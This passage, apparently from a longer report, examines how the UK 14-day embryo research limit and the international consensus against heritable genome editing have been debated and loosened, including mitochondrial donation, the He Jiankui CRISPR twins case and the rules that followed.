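Supporters of a longer limit call the period from day 14 to about day 28 a "black box" in human development. The first organs begin to form in those two weeks, but scientists have little to study except old specimen collections, animals and laboratory models. After that, they can also study tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or a termination, although the supply is limited. Supporters hope that studying the earlier period would help explain miscarriage, heart defects and spina bifida, and make IVF safer and more successful.

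The International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body, was the first to loosen its rule. Its guidelines had prohibited growing embryos past 14 days, but in 2021 it removed that prohibition without setting a new time limit. Instead, a specialised committee could decide whether a particular experiment justified more time, where local law and public opinion allowed. In Kaplow's terms, the society replaced a rule with a standard. This changed nothing in Britain, where the Act still applied, but it mattered more in the United States, where many laboratories had only guidelines to follow.

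Official advisers in Europe preferred a new fixed limit. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended extending the Dutch limit to 28 days, according to the law firm Bristows. The HFEA's board also backed a longer limit in November 2024. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the decision at a PET conference marking 40 years since the Warnock report, and PET gives the proposed limit as 28 days. Thompson said that longer experiments should serve the purposes already in the Act and that the embryo's "special status" would remain a guiding principle. The HFEA acknowledged that only Parliament could make the change.

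Parliament has shown little urgency about changing the 14-day limit. When the House of Lords debated fertility law on June 4, 2026, most speakers talked about private clinics, online services and surrogacy, according to the official record (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, asked for a power to extend the limit, and the Bishop of Chelmsford asked the House to keep it. Baroness Blake replied for the government that there was no time to reform the Act in the current session. Even the regulator had other priorities by then. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for members, lists proposals for reform on patient safety, online services and financial penalties, but none on the 14-day limit.

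The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a 30-day limit in its final report, published in December 2026. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute welcomed the proposal and its requirement for "robust review and oversight". Earlier that year the Council had told Parliament that it aimed to map the options rather than "advocate for a particular outcome", so recommending a single limit went further than its stated plan.

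France is also preparing to update its bioethics law. Willows (2026), in *Embryo research and stem cells in France*, discusses what the update might change for embryos, stem cells and embryo models.

A longer limit would not by itself produce much research. The number of embryos British patients donated to science fell from about 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019. Unwillingness may not be the main problem, since 58% of the 188 IVF patients in a 2017 HFEA survey said they would rather donate spare embryos to research than discard them. But donors must agree to a named project, and only 12 clinics, about a tenth of the British total, actively recruit for one.

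### What the public has said

In the main British poll, conducted for the BBC in 2017, YouGov asked 1,740 people about a 28-day limit. Of these, 48% supported the extension, 19% wanted to keep the 14-day limit, 10% wanted to ban embryo research altogether and 23% were unsure.

In 2023 the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a British research programme, commissioned a public dialogue, in which people hear from experts before discussing a question. Participants were generally open to reviewing the limit or extending it modestly, especially if the research could help with miscarriage or IVF. They also worried about slippery slopes and misuse, and wanted to keep clear boundaries.

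For its review, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics held a citizens' summit of 110 people, roughly representative of the British population, and a series of conversations with groups that medical research often overlooks. Organisers used nine fictional audio stories to present three possible policies. In one, a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and their Christian faith. In another, a woman and her aunt, a doctor, talk about research into repeated miscarriage. The stories are online at the council's *Public dialogue*. Norah Fogarty of King's College London, who had reviewed one of the council's earlier briefings, said that 110 was a normal size for such an exercise and that a 30-day limit fits what the public expects from the research.

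Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, was much less impressed. Smajdor said that the prospect of medical benefits had swayed the public, but that people know about those benefits only because they hear about them from scientists, who have the most to gain from a longer limit. Smajdor also recalled the early promises, which now seem exaggerated, that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases.

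This criticism is fair for a dialogue in particular, because the result depends partly on how participants are briefed, whereas a poll records what people think before any briefing. Wellcome, a large medical charity, also funded both the 2023 initiative and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics review. That doesn't show that either exercise was biased, and the 2017 poll pointed the same way without any briefing. Still, the two dialogues are less independent of each other, and of the researchers, than they might appear.

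### Embryo models

Scientists can already study something like the third week of development without using an embryo. They grow human pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any tissue of the body, in conditions where the cells arrange themselves into a structure resembling part or all of an early embryo, with no egg or sperm involved. Some of these embryo models, called gastruloids, closely resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days. Gastruloids generally lack the region that would form the brain and the tissues that an embryo needs for implantation.

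The 1990 Act limits research on a "live human embryo", and British scientists and officials do not count embryo models as such. A laboratory can therefore grow a model past day 14 without a licence. The only British rules specific to these models are in a voluntary code that PET and a Cambridge research network published in 2024. In July 2025 the health minister Baroness Merron told the Lords that the government had made no formal assessment of how to regulate them (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025).

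Scientists found a way to study the same stage of development without any change to the definition of an embryo, by using embryo models that the definition does not cover. In Australia, however, the legal definition includes anything with a human genome that could develop as far as the primitive streak, whatever its origin. The regulator there decided that some models qualify, which has effectively halted the research.

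A British court could conceivably do the same, since the judges in the cloning case eventually applied the Act to embryos that no sperm had fertilised. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics worries about such legal action and wants Parliament to state that embryo models are legally distinct from embryos. It also wants a ban on putting a model into a person or an animal for reproduction, and a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial of more flexible rules. The ban would be a new bright line based on what people do with a model rather than on its age.

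Embryo models weaken the case for extending the 14-day limit by giving scientists an alternative to embryos. But scientists have to check the models against real embryos, and they have little to check them against for days 14 to 28, so better models may well increase the demand for older embryos. The council doubts that models will ever replace embryos completely.

They also make the law harder to justify. If a model came to resemble an embryo in every way that matters, it would be odd to protect one and not the other. Naomi Moris and colleagues have proposed an ethical framework for deciding which features do matter, as Starr (2026) reports in *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?*

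### Moral boundary or policy tool

The Bishop of Chelmsford defended the limit as a moral boundary. The bishop, who has three children after years of fertility treatment, accepted that research on days 14 to 28 might lead to therapies, but said the limit "should not be overstepped" because individuation and identity bear on an embryo's moral status. Improvements in laboratories' ability to grow embryos don't affect this argument.

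However, few moral traditions draw their line at day 14. Many Christians believe that an embryo deserves protection from conception, so for them the existing law allows too much. Jewish sources often treat day 40 as important, and Islamic scholars place the arrival of the soul between day 40 and day 120, but the Nuffield ethics briefing warns against reading either view as approval for any experiment before those days. Many people think that an embryo's moral status grows gradually, which means that research at day 20 can be acceptable but needs a better reason than research at day 10.

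Smajdor doubts that the limit was ever a moral constraint. It may have been only a "pragmatic symbol" that reassured the public that some things were off limits to scientists, at a time when scientists couldn't do them anyway. Some supporters of revision also see the limit as a policy tool, but view it more favourably. The ethics briefing cites a 2018 paper by Chan for the idea of a regulatory "fence", a place to stop, review new evidence and decide whether to go further. On this view, a willingness to reconsider is part of good regulation.

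The Warnock committee denied that anything morally decisive happens on day 14, which fits the policy reading better. But a policy compromise also involves a kind of promise. People uneasy about embryo research let it begin in return for a firm stopping point. If Parliament moves that point soon after the limit first restricts anyone, those people will have got very little for their concession.

Unlike the 1974 halt on recombinant DNA experiments, the Act also sets no conditions for relaxing the limit, so supporters and critics cannot agree on what evidence would justify a change. Even so, the British campaign for a longer limit is not erosion, because its advocates have published their reasons and asked Parliament for an open vote.

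### Would 28 days be as firm?

A 28-day limit would be as easy to check as the 14-day limit, with the same licences, records and criminal penalty. It would also have some justification, because donated tissue becomes available at about that age, which should reduce the need for laboratory embryos.

But no single event at day 28 is as distinctive as the primitive streak. By then the heart is beating and the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord is closing, so opponents could point to features that a two-week embryo lacks. The experts also disagree on the number. The Dutch and British bodies chose 28 days, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics chose 30. The difference hardly matters biologically, but it matters more for a bright line, which holds partly because everybody expects the same number. And if the main argument for 28 days is the supply of donated tissue, a shortage of that tissue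 would become an argument for extending the limit to 35 days.

The sensible version of the slippery-slope worry comes from people who don't object to day 15 in itself but doubt that anyone could defend the next limit once the 14-day limit is given up. Parliament has not moved the limit in 36 years, which is mildly reassuring, but for 26 of those years nobody had a practical reason to ask for a change.

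The procedure for changing the limit may matter more than the new number of days. Deech suggested letting ministers extend it by statutory instrument, a form of law that Parliament approves or rejects but normally cannot amend. Neither the first extension nor any later one would then need a full Act. Parliament used a statutory instrument to allow mitochondrial donation in 2015.

A new limit might also go untested for a long time. The methods used to grow monkey embryos to day 27 may not work on human embryos, and growing human embryos further would probably require substitutes for the placenta and the umbilical cord. If Parliament chose 28 days now, it would again be forbidding something no laboratory has shown it can do.

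## Germline editing before 2018: from prohibition to conditions

The 14-day limit applies to embryos that stay in the laboratory. A separate rule prohibits editing the DNA of embryos that will become children. This rule covers heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos (the germline) used to start a pregnancy, so later generations inherit the change. It does not cover somatic editing, which changes DNA in body cells, so the change ends with the patient.

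For about half a century, most scientists and ethicists treated genetic changes to a patient's non-reproductive cells as medicine and heritable changes as off limits. Between 2015 and 2018 the laws hardly changed, but several influential expert bodies moved from opposing heritable editing to listing the conditions under which they would accept it.

### Where the boundary came from

The boundary came out of an argument over eugenics, the project of improving the human species by controlling who has children. In *The Human Gene Editing Debate*, the sociologist John Evans (2020) traces it to the years after 1953, when the discovery of DNA's structure led some biologists to hope they could rewrite the species' genes chemically. By 1970, talk of doing this was alarming the public, and other geneticists feared for their funding.

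Scientists who wanted to treat sick patients responded by drawing two lines, one between body cells and the germline, and the other between curing disease and enhancing healthy people. Everything they hoped to do soon was on the permitted side of both. Even the theologian Paul Ramsey, whom Evans calls the fiercest critic of genetic engineering, accepted gene therapy for existing patients on those terms.

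The germline boundary had good reasons behind it. A patient can consent to treatment, and if it goes wrong the harm ends with that patient, whereas a mistake in the germline could pass to all of a child's descendants. Many theologians then in the debate also thought redesigning the species usurped God's role.

Respecting the boundary also required little sacrifice. Gene transfer in humans barely worked before the 2010s. Doctors made the first approved attempt to treat an inherited disease this way in 1990, on a patient without a functioning immune system. By then, couples at risk of passing on a disease were also gaining the option of testing several IVF embryos and implanting a healthy one. Evans published a first book on the debate in 2002 and then left the subject, convinced that germline modification would always be impossible.

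In the United States the prohibition was never quite absolute. The federal body that regulated gene therapy wrote in 1985 that it would "not at present entertain proposals for germline alterations". The same year W. French Anderson, a gene therapy researcher, named three conditions for attempting germline therapy (Hildt 2016, *Human Germline Interventions*). Somatic therapy would need a record of being safe and effective, animal research would have to show that the germline method was reliable, and an informed public would have to approve.

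### Article 13

European governments wrote a firmer rule in the Oviedo Convention of 1997, the Council of Europe treaty to which the cloning protocol was later added. Article 13 allows an intervention to modify the human genome only if it is meant to prevent, diagnose or treat disease and does not set out to change the genes that later generations inherit.

Article 13 bans heritable changes only when they are the aim of an intervention, so a cancer drug that happens to damage a patient's sperm does not breach it. For intended changes, the article contains no exception for serious disease and no safety test that better technique could one day pass. It binds only the states that joined the convention. Britain and the United States, whose academies and councils later wrote most of the influential statements about relaxing the rule, did not join.

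### Britain's exception for mitochondria

Britain had its own ban, a 2008 law that lets clinics place only "permitted" embryos in a woman and excludes any egg or embryo with altered nuclear or mitochondrial DNA. The same law let ministers propose an exception for serious mitochondrial disease, and Parliament approved one in February 2015.

Mitochondria supply a cell with energy. They carry 37 genes of their own, compared with about 20,000 in the nucleus, and children inherit them from their mothers. Faults in those genes can damage the brain, heart and muscles, and some affected babies die. Mitochondrial donation replaces the mother's mitochondria with a donor's. One version, called pronuclear transfer, works as follows.

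1. An embryologist fertilises the mother's egg and a donor's egg, usually with the father's sperm.
2. Within a day each egg contains two pronuclei, small packages holding the DNA from the egg and from the sperm. The embryologist removes the pronuclei from the donor's egg and discards them.
3. The embryologist moves the parents' pronuclei into the emptied donor egg, which still has the donor's healthy mitochondria.
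4. The egg develops into an embryo, and a doctor transfers it to the mother's uterus.

The second permitted method, spindle transfer, makes the same exchange before fertilisation. With either method, the child has the parents' nuclear DNA and mitochondria almost entirely from the donor. A daughter will pass those mitochondria on to her own children.

The government conceded that mitochondrial donation changes the germline but denied that it was genetic modification, a term it reserved for changes to nuclear DNA. Supporters added that mitochondrial genes have no known influence on appearance or personality. Critics objected that a genetic change passed to later generations is a heritable modification whatever ministers call it, and that the government had chosen its definition to suit its policy. The critics had the stronger argument on this point, since the 2008 law protected mitochondrial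 DNA as well as nuclear DNA.

A better defence of the exception is that it is narrow. The technique writes no new genetic sequence, its purpose is to avoid one class of disease, and the regulator must approve each case. Britain did not adopt the narrower rule that an American advisory panel recommended in 2016, which was to start with male embryos only. Men do not normally pass on their mitochondria, so that rule would have kept the change from being inherited.

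In July 2025 the Newcastle team that had developed the treatment reported that seven women had given birth to eight babies, four of them girls. The share of faulty mitochondrial DNA in the babies' blood ranged from undetectable to 16%, well below the level that usually causes disease. Britain has kept the exception as Parliament wrote it and still does not allow edits to nuclear DNA.

The technique has spread further abroad. An investigation by the news outlet STAT found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer it to travelling patients, according to a November 2026 article by Emma McDonald Kennedy for the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against heritable editing. The center also says that clinics have long promoted the technique for uses besides preventing mitochondrial disease, without evidence that it works for them.

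### Four statements in three years

Editing nuclear DNA became practical with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In January 2015, 18 people, mainly biologists, met in Napa, California, to discuss its possible uses. *Trust in Science* describes the meeting and the two papers that appeared that spring. One came from a group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise the recombinant DNA halt forty years earlier. The group wanted scientists to "strongly discourage" attempts to use germline editing in patients while research continued.

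The other paper was more bluntly titled "Don't edit the human germ line". Its authors included scientists who worked on somatic editing, according to The Hastings Center's *Scientists Disagree About the Ethics and Governance of Human Germline Editing*. These scientists had much the same interest as the geneticists of the 1970s, because a scandal over edited babies could have set back their own treatments.

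In April 2015, a Chinese team reported the first gene-edited human embryos. The embryos had an extra set of chromosomes and could not have become babies. The US National Institutes of Health responded that such research crossed "a line that should not be crossed" (Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu, 2016, *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing*).

In December 2015, the American, British and Chinese science academies hosted an international summit in Washington. Its organising committee, chaired by Baltimore, issued a statement on its own behalf. The committee accepted somatic treatments under existing rules, and laboratory research on edited embryos provided that nobody used them to start a pregnancy. It said heritable editing would be "irresponsible" unless and until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use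 was appropriate. The committee wanted this position revisited regularly.

**The US National Academies, February 2017.** A committee of 22 experts, including Evans and chaired by the biologist Richard Hynes and the bioethicist Alta Charo, went into much more detail. It opposed clinical trials for the time being but said that they could become acceptable under strict oversight. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018) counts ten requirements for that oversight. They include that the trial aim to prevent a serious disease, that the parents have no reasonable alternative, and that the edit only convert a faulty gene to a version common in healthy people. The requirements also include long-term follow-up and some mechanism to prevent extension to other uses. The committee did not endorse enhancement. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing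 in China*, a 2025 comparison of three countries' rules, notes that the committee called for neither a moratorium nor a prohibition.

The German Ethics Council noticed that the wording had changed from heritable editing being impermissible as long as its risks were undetermined to its being permissible if they were determined accurately. The new wording made knowing the risks enough to permit editing, which the old wording had left open. *The trust game*, an article on the debate, places the turning point at this change rather than at the birth of the first edited children.

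The 2017 committee also dropped the condition of societal consensus. According to Brokowski's table of the statements, the Washington summit had asked for consensus, while the National Academies encouraged only public input. There were practical reasons to leave it out, since it was probably the hardest condition to meet and nobody had said how to measure it. But it was also the only one of the summit's two main conditions that scientists could not satisfy by themselves. Everything else in this sequence was open argument about the rule, but dropping this condition comes closer to erosion by weaker wording.

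The next report, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Genome editing and human reproduction* (July 2018), went further. Karen Yeung, a professor of law and ethics at the University of Birmingham who chaired the working group, told *The Guardian* that there was "no reason to rule it out in principle". Under the group's two main conditions, an edit must be intended to serve the welfare of the future child and should not be expected to increase disadvantage, discrimination or division in society. Neither condition mentions disease, so the group did not rely on the distinction between treatment and enhancement that the Americans had kept.

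Williams reported in *Bioethics Council* that British law still prohibited heritable editing and that the council wanted a public debate before any change, not an immediate one. The Center for Genetics and Society replied that the council was defying "widespread global agreement", written into many countries' laws, and had reduced the ethics to a short checklist.

The second international summit opened in Hong Kong in November 2018, just after He Jiankui announced the birth of the edited twins. In its closing statement, the organising committee, again chaired by Baltimore, condemned the experiment and judged the risks still too great to permit clinical trials. But it also said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards such trials, meaning the steps from laboratory to patient. Its criteria included a compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, independent oversight and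 long-term follow-up. The committee asked for attention to societal effects instead of the broad societal consensus required by the 2015 statement.

Evans later wrote that the summit's leaders "implicitly agreed" with He that germline intervention is acceptable in principle if it is safe and protects the people involved (quoted in Ricks 2021, *Are we ready?*). This is a fair reading of the committee's principles, although the committee asked for more than safety.

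### How typical these bodies were

Brokowski compared 61 ethics statements that governments, companies, scientific societies and other groups had issued since 2015. The survey appeared in April 2018, so it covers the first two of the four statements above. It sorts them like this:

| Position on heritable editing | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impermissible now | 33 | 54% |
| Impermissible now, but expressly open to it under conditions | 7 | 11% |
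| Unclear or not addressed | 18 | 30% |
| Open to exploring it further | 3 | 5% |

Brokowski writes that few groups would go as far as the academies' 2017 committee in tentatively supporting germline editing. The most permissive included Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences and two Dutch advisory bodies writing jointly, who thought doctors might even have a moral obligation to offer editing if it became safe and effective.

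The survey also makes the change between 2015 and 2017 look smaller. Brokowski puts the Washington summit and the National Academies in the same group of seven, which opposed germline editing for now but were open to it under conditions. On that reading, the National Academies mostly spelled out what the summit had already implied.

Calls for a formal halt had become rare before the first edited child was born. Nine of the 61 statements endorsed some form of moratorium, and all nine date from 2015 or 2016. Three expressly rejected one, two of them in 2017. Different bodies published in different years, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind.

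The large majority against heritable editing was also less solid than it looks. Nearly all the statements cited safety, an objection that better technique can remove. The companies Intellia and CRISPR Therapeutics and the Council of Europe all opposed heritable editing, but they had very different stakes in the question and could easily disagree once the risks fell.

### Evans on why the barrier fell

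In *Setting ethical limits on human gene editing*, Evans (2021) argues that the boundary between somatic and germline editing had weakened "to the level of ineffectiveness", with nothing to replace it. Evans pictures the debate as a slope, with curing a sick patient at the top, a society of genetically designed classes at the bottom, and barriers in between that are supposed to stop people from sliding down.

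A barrier is strong when nobody can make the acts it allows look like the acts it forbids. Evans names two things that can make them look alike. One is a continuous scale. If a rule lets doctors help a patient die when the chance of surviving the year is 10%, there is no good reason to refuse a patient whose chance is 11%. The other is a vague category. If editing out a risk of heart disease is acceptable because heart disease is a disease, it is hard to refuse the same for cancer. A strong barrier also requires that people, by the values they hold, approve of what it allows and condemn what it forbids.

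By that standard, the germline boundary was very strong at first, because it separated changes to an individual patient from changes to the human species. Evans gives several reasons why it weakened.

- The people in the debate changed. In the 1970s and 1980s government commissions wanted principles that any citizen could accept, and settled on autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Professional bioethicists worked with those four, and the theologians who had defended nature or God's will mostly left.
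- Doing good then began to apply on both sides. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters argued that it would be more efficient to correct a faulty gene once, in an embryo, than to treat each generation afresh. The target was now a future patient with the same disease, and the change to the species became a side effect.
- Some lawyers and ethicists treated genetic choices as part of reproductive freedom, which would allow far more than the prevention of disease.
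- Embryo testing had already let parents choose which genes to pass on. Hardly anyone noticed that this, too, shaped future generations.

These arguments were in print by the early 1990s, but most participants still respected the boundary, partly because nobody could cross it, so nobody gained by attacking it. CRISPR removed that technical barrier. Evans has since warned against treating technical difficulty as a barrier, telling an audience in Wisconsin that it is "a loser move to bet against human ingenuity", as The Badger Herald reported.

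Evans's account explains the changing arguments well, but "fall" is too strong a word for 2018. Evans counts a barrier as fallen when a majority of participants agree that it has, but only ten of the 61 statements in Brokowski's survey were expressly open to heritable editing. Evans's answer is that a true barrier forbids an act whatever the circumstances, and that a rule of "not until it is safe" is only a speed bump. By that definition, however, the American boundary had been partly a speed bump since 1985, and people noticed this only when CRISPR made heritable editing more feasible.

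Evans (2018), in *The road to enhancement, via human gene editing*, rejects the obvious replacement, a line between disease and enhancement. Drug companies keep defining new diseases, plastic surgeons already treat healthy people, and many deaf people do not think they have a disease. A line between selecting embryos and modifying them would be stronger, because selection can only use genes that the parents already have. Nobody drew that line when embryo testing began, and it would rule out heritable editing entirely.

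Evans's book describes another strong barrier further down the slope, which would let parents edit a child's trait up to the population median but not above it. This fits a widely shared idea of fairness, since it helps people who start with a disadvantage without putting anyone ahead. But height and memory vary continuously, so a family held at the 50th percentile could ask what is wrong with the 51st, which is the kind of slipping Evans warns about. The regulator would also have to predict an embryo's traits accurately enough to know when an edit had reached the limit.

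### Was the old line worth keeping?

Gyngell and colleagues argued in 2016 that the boundary was never well justified, so moving it would be progress. Their question was whether to permit and fund research, and they did not want edited embryos brought to birth while the method still caused unintended mutations. Their case for eventual use starts with couples whom embryo testing cannot help. A person with two copies of the Huntington's disease gene will pass it to every child, and about 19% of women who have IVF produce only one viable embryo, so they have no others to choose from.

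They then consider the reasons for treating the germline as special. Future people cannot consent to germline editing, but they could not consent to the introduction of smartphones either, and parents make irreversible decisions for their children all the time. Older fathers pass on more new mutations, yet few people think their sperm should be screened. Farming changed the human genome by favouring people who could digest starch and milk. They argue that if these influences on later generations are acceptable, heritability alone cannot make a change wrong, and that editing should be judged by whether its expected benefits outweigh its risks.

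This argument is persuasive against the idea that the germline is untouchable. It is weaker against the case for a cautious rule, because a deliberate edit can be copied across many families, while one father's random mutation cannot. Gyngell and colleagues raise a version of this risk themselves, noting that disabling the CCR5 gene to protect against HIV might leave people more vulnerable to some future infection.

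Hildt, writing the same year, saw no powerful new argument for germline editing. Embryo testing already helped most families, and the couples it could not help were very rare. In Hildt's view, the old arguments were no more or less plausible than before, and the momentum came from the technique itself. Gyngell and colleagues could accept this, since an argument can be right for decades before anyone has a reason to act on it. But it suggests that the experts who moved the boundary were responding more to a new ability than to new reasons.

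The main disagreement with Evans is over whether heritable editing can be limited once it is allowed. The Center for Genetics and Society predicts that once anyone opens the way to it, limiting its spread will be "extraordinarily difficult". Gyngell and colleagues concede that if enhancement were a grave moral risk and regulators could not prevent it, there might be a reason not to develop editing for clinical use. They think regulators could prevent it, and cite embryo testing as a technology that regulation has kept to medical uses. That is true in Britain, where clinics need a licence and may test only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. But in the United States, no federal law limits what parents may test for, and clinics openly offer to select a baby's sex.

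## The CRISPR babies and the rules that followed

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, began heritable editing while expert bodies were still working out conditions for it. On November 25, 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR. A third edited child was born later. The ban on heritable editing has therefore been clearly breached, unlike the ban on cloned babies and the 14-day limit.

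### The experiment

He Jiankui targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to get into cells. About 1% of people of northern European descent have two copies of the gene with the same 32 DNA letters missing, and HIV rarely infects them. He wanted to give children a similar resistance.

In each couple the father had HIV and the mother did not. Chinese investigators later reported that eight couples had joined and one had dropped out. The team washed the father's sperm to remove the virus, injected one sperm into each egg, and then injected the CRISPR protein with a guide molecule that directs it to the CCR5 gene. CRISPR cuts the gene, and the cell often adds or loses a few DNA letters when it repairs the cut, which can disable the gene. A few days later the team took several cells from each embryo to see what had changed. He Jiankui told the Associated Press that the team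 had edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 in six implantation attempts before the twin pregnancy.

The results were poor even by the experiment's own standard. The data He Jiankui presented in Hong Kong showed changes to both copies of CCR5 in one twin but to only one copy in the other, who would therefore still make the protein. Neither girl had the natural 32-letter deletion, and nobody had tested whether their new versions of the gene protect against HIV. The team knew before transferring the embryos that one was only partly edited.

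The girls had no medical need for the edit either. Caplan (2019) points out in *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* that clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV without editing genes. At best, the twins gained some protection against catching the virus later. Mullin (2025) reports in *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* that scientists complained this amounted to enhancement.

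The parents signed a 23-page consent form that, according to Caplan, devoted more space to who controlled the baby pictures than to the risks. The team was also seeking patents and stood to profit from the fertility clinic. Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had forged the ethics approval certificate, while *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* says that the institution's ethics committee failed to follow the regulations. On either account, nobody independent had properly reviewed the experiment. The investigators also said that He had sent other people to take the fathers' blood tests, because Chinese rules denied fertility treatment to people with HIV.

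### Who knew

Several American academics had heard about the plans. Greely, a law professor at Stanford, names seven who had discussed embryo editing with He Jiankui: Matthew Porteus, Stephen Quake and William Hurlbut at Stanford, Mark DeWitt at Berkeley, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello at the University of Massachusetts, Ben Hurlbut at Arizona State University, and Michael Deem at Rice University, who collaborated with him. All seven said they had advised against it. Several suspected He Jiankui might go ahead anyway, and a few knew about the pregnancies months before the announcement. By Greely's account, none disclosed what they knew. Stanford later cleared its three faculty members of misconduct.

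Greely thinks they should have spoken up, but takes their reasons for staying silent seriously. Scientists share unpublished work expecting colleagues to keep it confidential, and a scientist who reports a rival risks a libel suit. Porteus considered telling someone but did not know whom to tell. Greely therefore suggests a duty to report suspect research, with a body to receive the reports and legal protection for people who make them in good faith. He wonders who would be willing to run that body, since it would also have to deal with complaints from jealous rivals.

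### The conviction

More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so. The government stopped the work, and He Jiankui's university fired him. On December 30, 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (Liu, 2020) reports that one colleague received two years in prison and another a suspended sentence of 18 months.

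The court convicted the three of illegal medical practice because none of them had a doctor's licence. A Chinese guideline already prohibited editing embryos for reproduction, but no Chinese law specifically made it a crime. By the court's reasoning, a licensed doctor might have escaped the charge. Liu also thinks the penalty was light, because Chinese law treats offences punishable by up to three years in prison as minor. The maximum sentence for similar conduct would be 10 years in Britain and 20 in France.

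### Did softer wording encourage the experiment?

The US academies' report of February 2017 may have encouraged He Jiankui. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that he had cited it as a green light, and Chinese investigators dated the start of the experiment to March 2017, weeks after the report appeared. Greely believes that He Jiankui expected to become a hero, an expectation that makes more sense if he thought the experts were nearly ready to accept edited babies.

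But the case against a causal link is stronger. The investigators found that He Jiankui had started putting a team together in June 2016, eight months before the academies published anything. The experiment also failed the academies' most important tests, since the couples had reasonable alternatives and the edit did not correct a faulty gene, so anyone relying on the report in good faith would have had to stop. A Chinese guideline already prohibited the experiment, and firmer wording in an American report would probably not have deterred someone willing to forge an ethics certificate.

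The 2017 report may still have provided a useful excuse, because a scientist can claim to meet a list of conditions, and colleagues then have to examine that claim in detail. A flat prohibition has no conditions that a scientist could claim to meet.

### The moratorium dispute of 2019

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. They included the geneticist Eric Lander, the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, and Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call for the recombinant DNA halt. They did not object to laboratory research on edited embryos. Under their plan, governments would allow no edited births for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use only if it had given public notice, consulted other countries and shown that its society broadly agreed.

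Other leading scientists disliked the idea. David Baltimore, who had chaired the first two summits, preferred to keep policy flexible. Greely called the demand for a formal moratorium "political theater". The practice was already illegal in the United States, Britain, most of Europe and apparently China, and expert bodies had repeatedly said that nobody should attempt it until certain conditions held. In Greely's view that was already a moratorium, one that would last until the conditions were met rather than for a set number of years. A binding treaty would add something, but years of negotiation might fail to produce one.

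The two kinds of halt work differently in practice, although Greely is right about the logic. During a fixed period nobody may start, whatever they think they have achieved, whereas a conditional halt gives people a reason to argue that the conditions now hold. It also matters who decides. Greely complained that the Hong Kong organisers had left public acceptance out of their conditions, which could easily suggest that scientists alone would decide. The *Nature* group's plan would have put public acceptance back. Greely eventually conceded that accepting the word "moratorium" might be a good tactical move.

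### New conditions and an overdue review

The American and British academies responded to the scandal with another set of conditions. They convened a commission with members from ten countries, which made 11 recommendations in 2020 on how heritable editing might one day reach patients. The commission also identified mosaicism as a serious obstacle. CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells, or edits them in different ways. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a good result is weak evidence about the rest. The commission found it "difficult to envision" a method of checking every cell before the embryo goes into the uterus.

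In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its 14-day limit and moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". Both labels forbid the practice, but the new one suggests that permission will come, so the change is a small example of a prohibition eroding through weaker wording.

The World Health Organization published a governance framework that year. It recommended a register of trials and a confidential way to report malpractice, which Porteus had lacked. It also asked for a review of progress within three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (Borham, Elgarhy and colleagues, 2026) reports that no such review had appeared by the end of 2025, that the register is voluntary, and that no independent body checks whether researchers comply.

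The third international summit, in London in March 2023, was firmer than the one in Hong Kong. Its organisers said that heritable editing remained unacceptable for the time being because nobody had established that it was safe and effective. They also cited the unfinished public and policy debate, so a lack of social agreement was again among the reasons to wait.

South Africa briefly moved towards permission in 2024, when its national research ethics council issued guidelines that set out a route for germline research and anticipated eventual clinical use. Critics objected to the prospect of edited children, and the council revoked the guidelines in July 2025. Borham and colleagues blame the procedure, because the council had consulted only research ethics committees. They consider the content of the guidelines strong, so they see the revocation as a loss. For someone who wants the ban to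 last, the revocation showed that public objections could still reverse a step towards permission.

### National laws

China closed the legal gap the trial had exposed. Its Civil Code and Criminal Law now prohibit implanting an edited embryo in a human or an animal, and the criminal provision, in force since March 2021, allows up to seven years in prison. China added national rules on ethics review in 2023, and in 2024 the science ministry issued guidelines that ruled out clinical research on germline editing. Enforcement may be harder than the wording of these rules suggests. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes overlapping duties among several agencies, including the health commission, the drug regulator and the science ministry.

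In the most complete international count, from 2020, researchers found relevant policies in 96 of the 106 countries they examined, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021). Of those 96, 70 had clear policies against heritable editing, and none expressly allowed it. The researchers classed another five, including the United Arab Emirates, as prohibiting it with possible exceptions.

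These policies differ in strength. Liu cites an older survey of 39 countries in which 25 had a legislated ban and four, including China and Japan, had a ban only in guidelines. The count also leaves out dozens of countries the researchers never examined.

### The American budget clause

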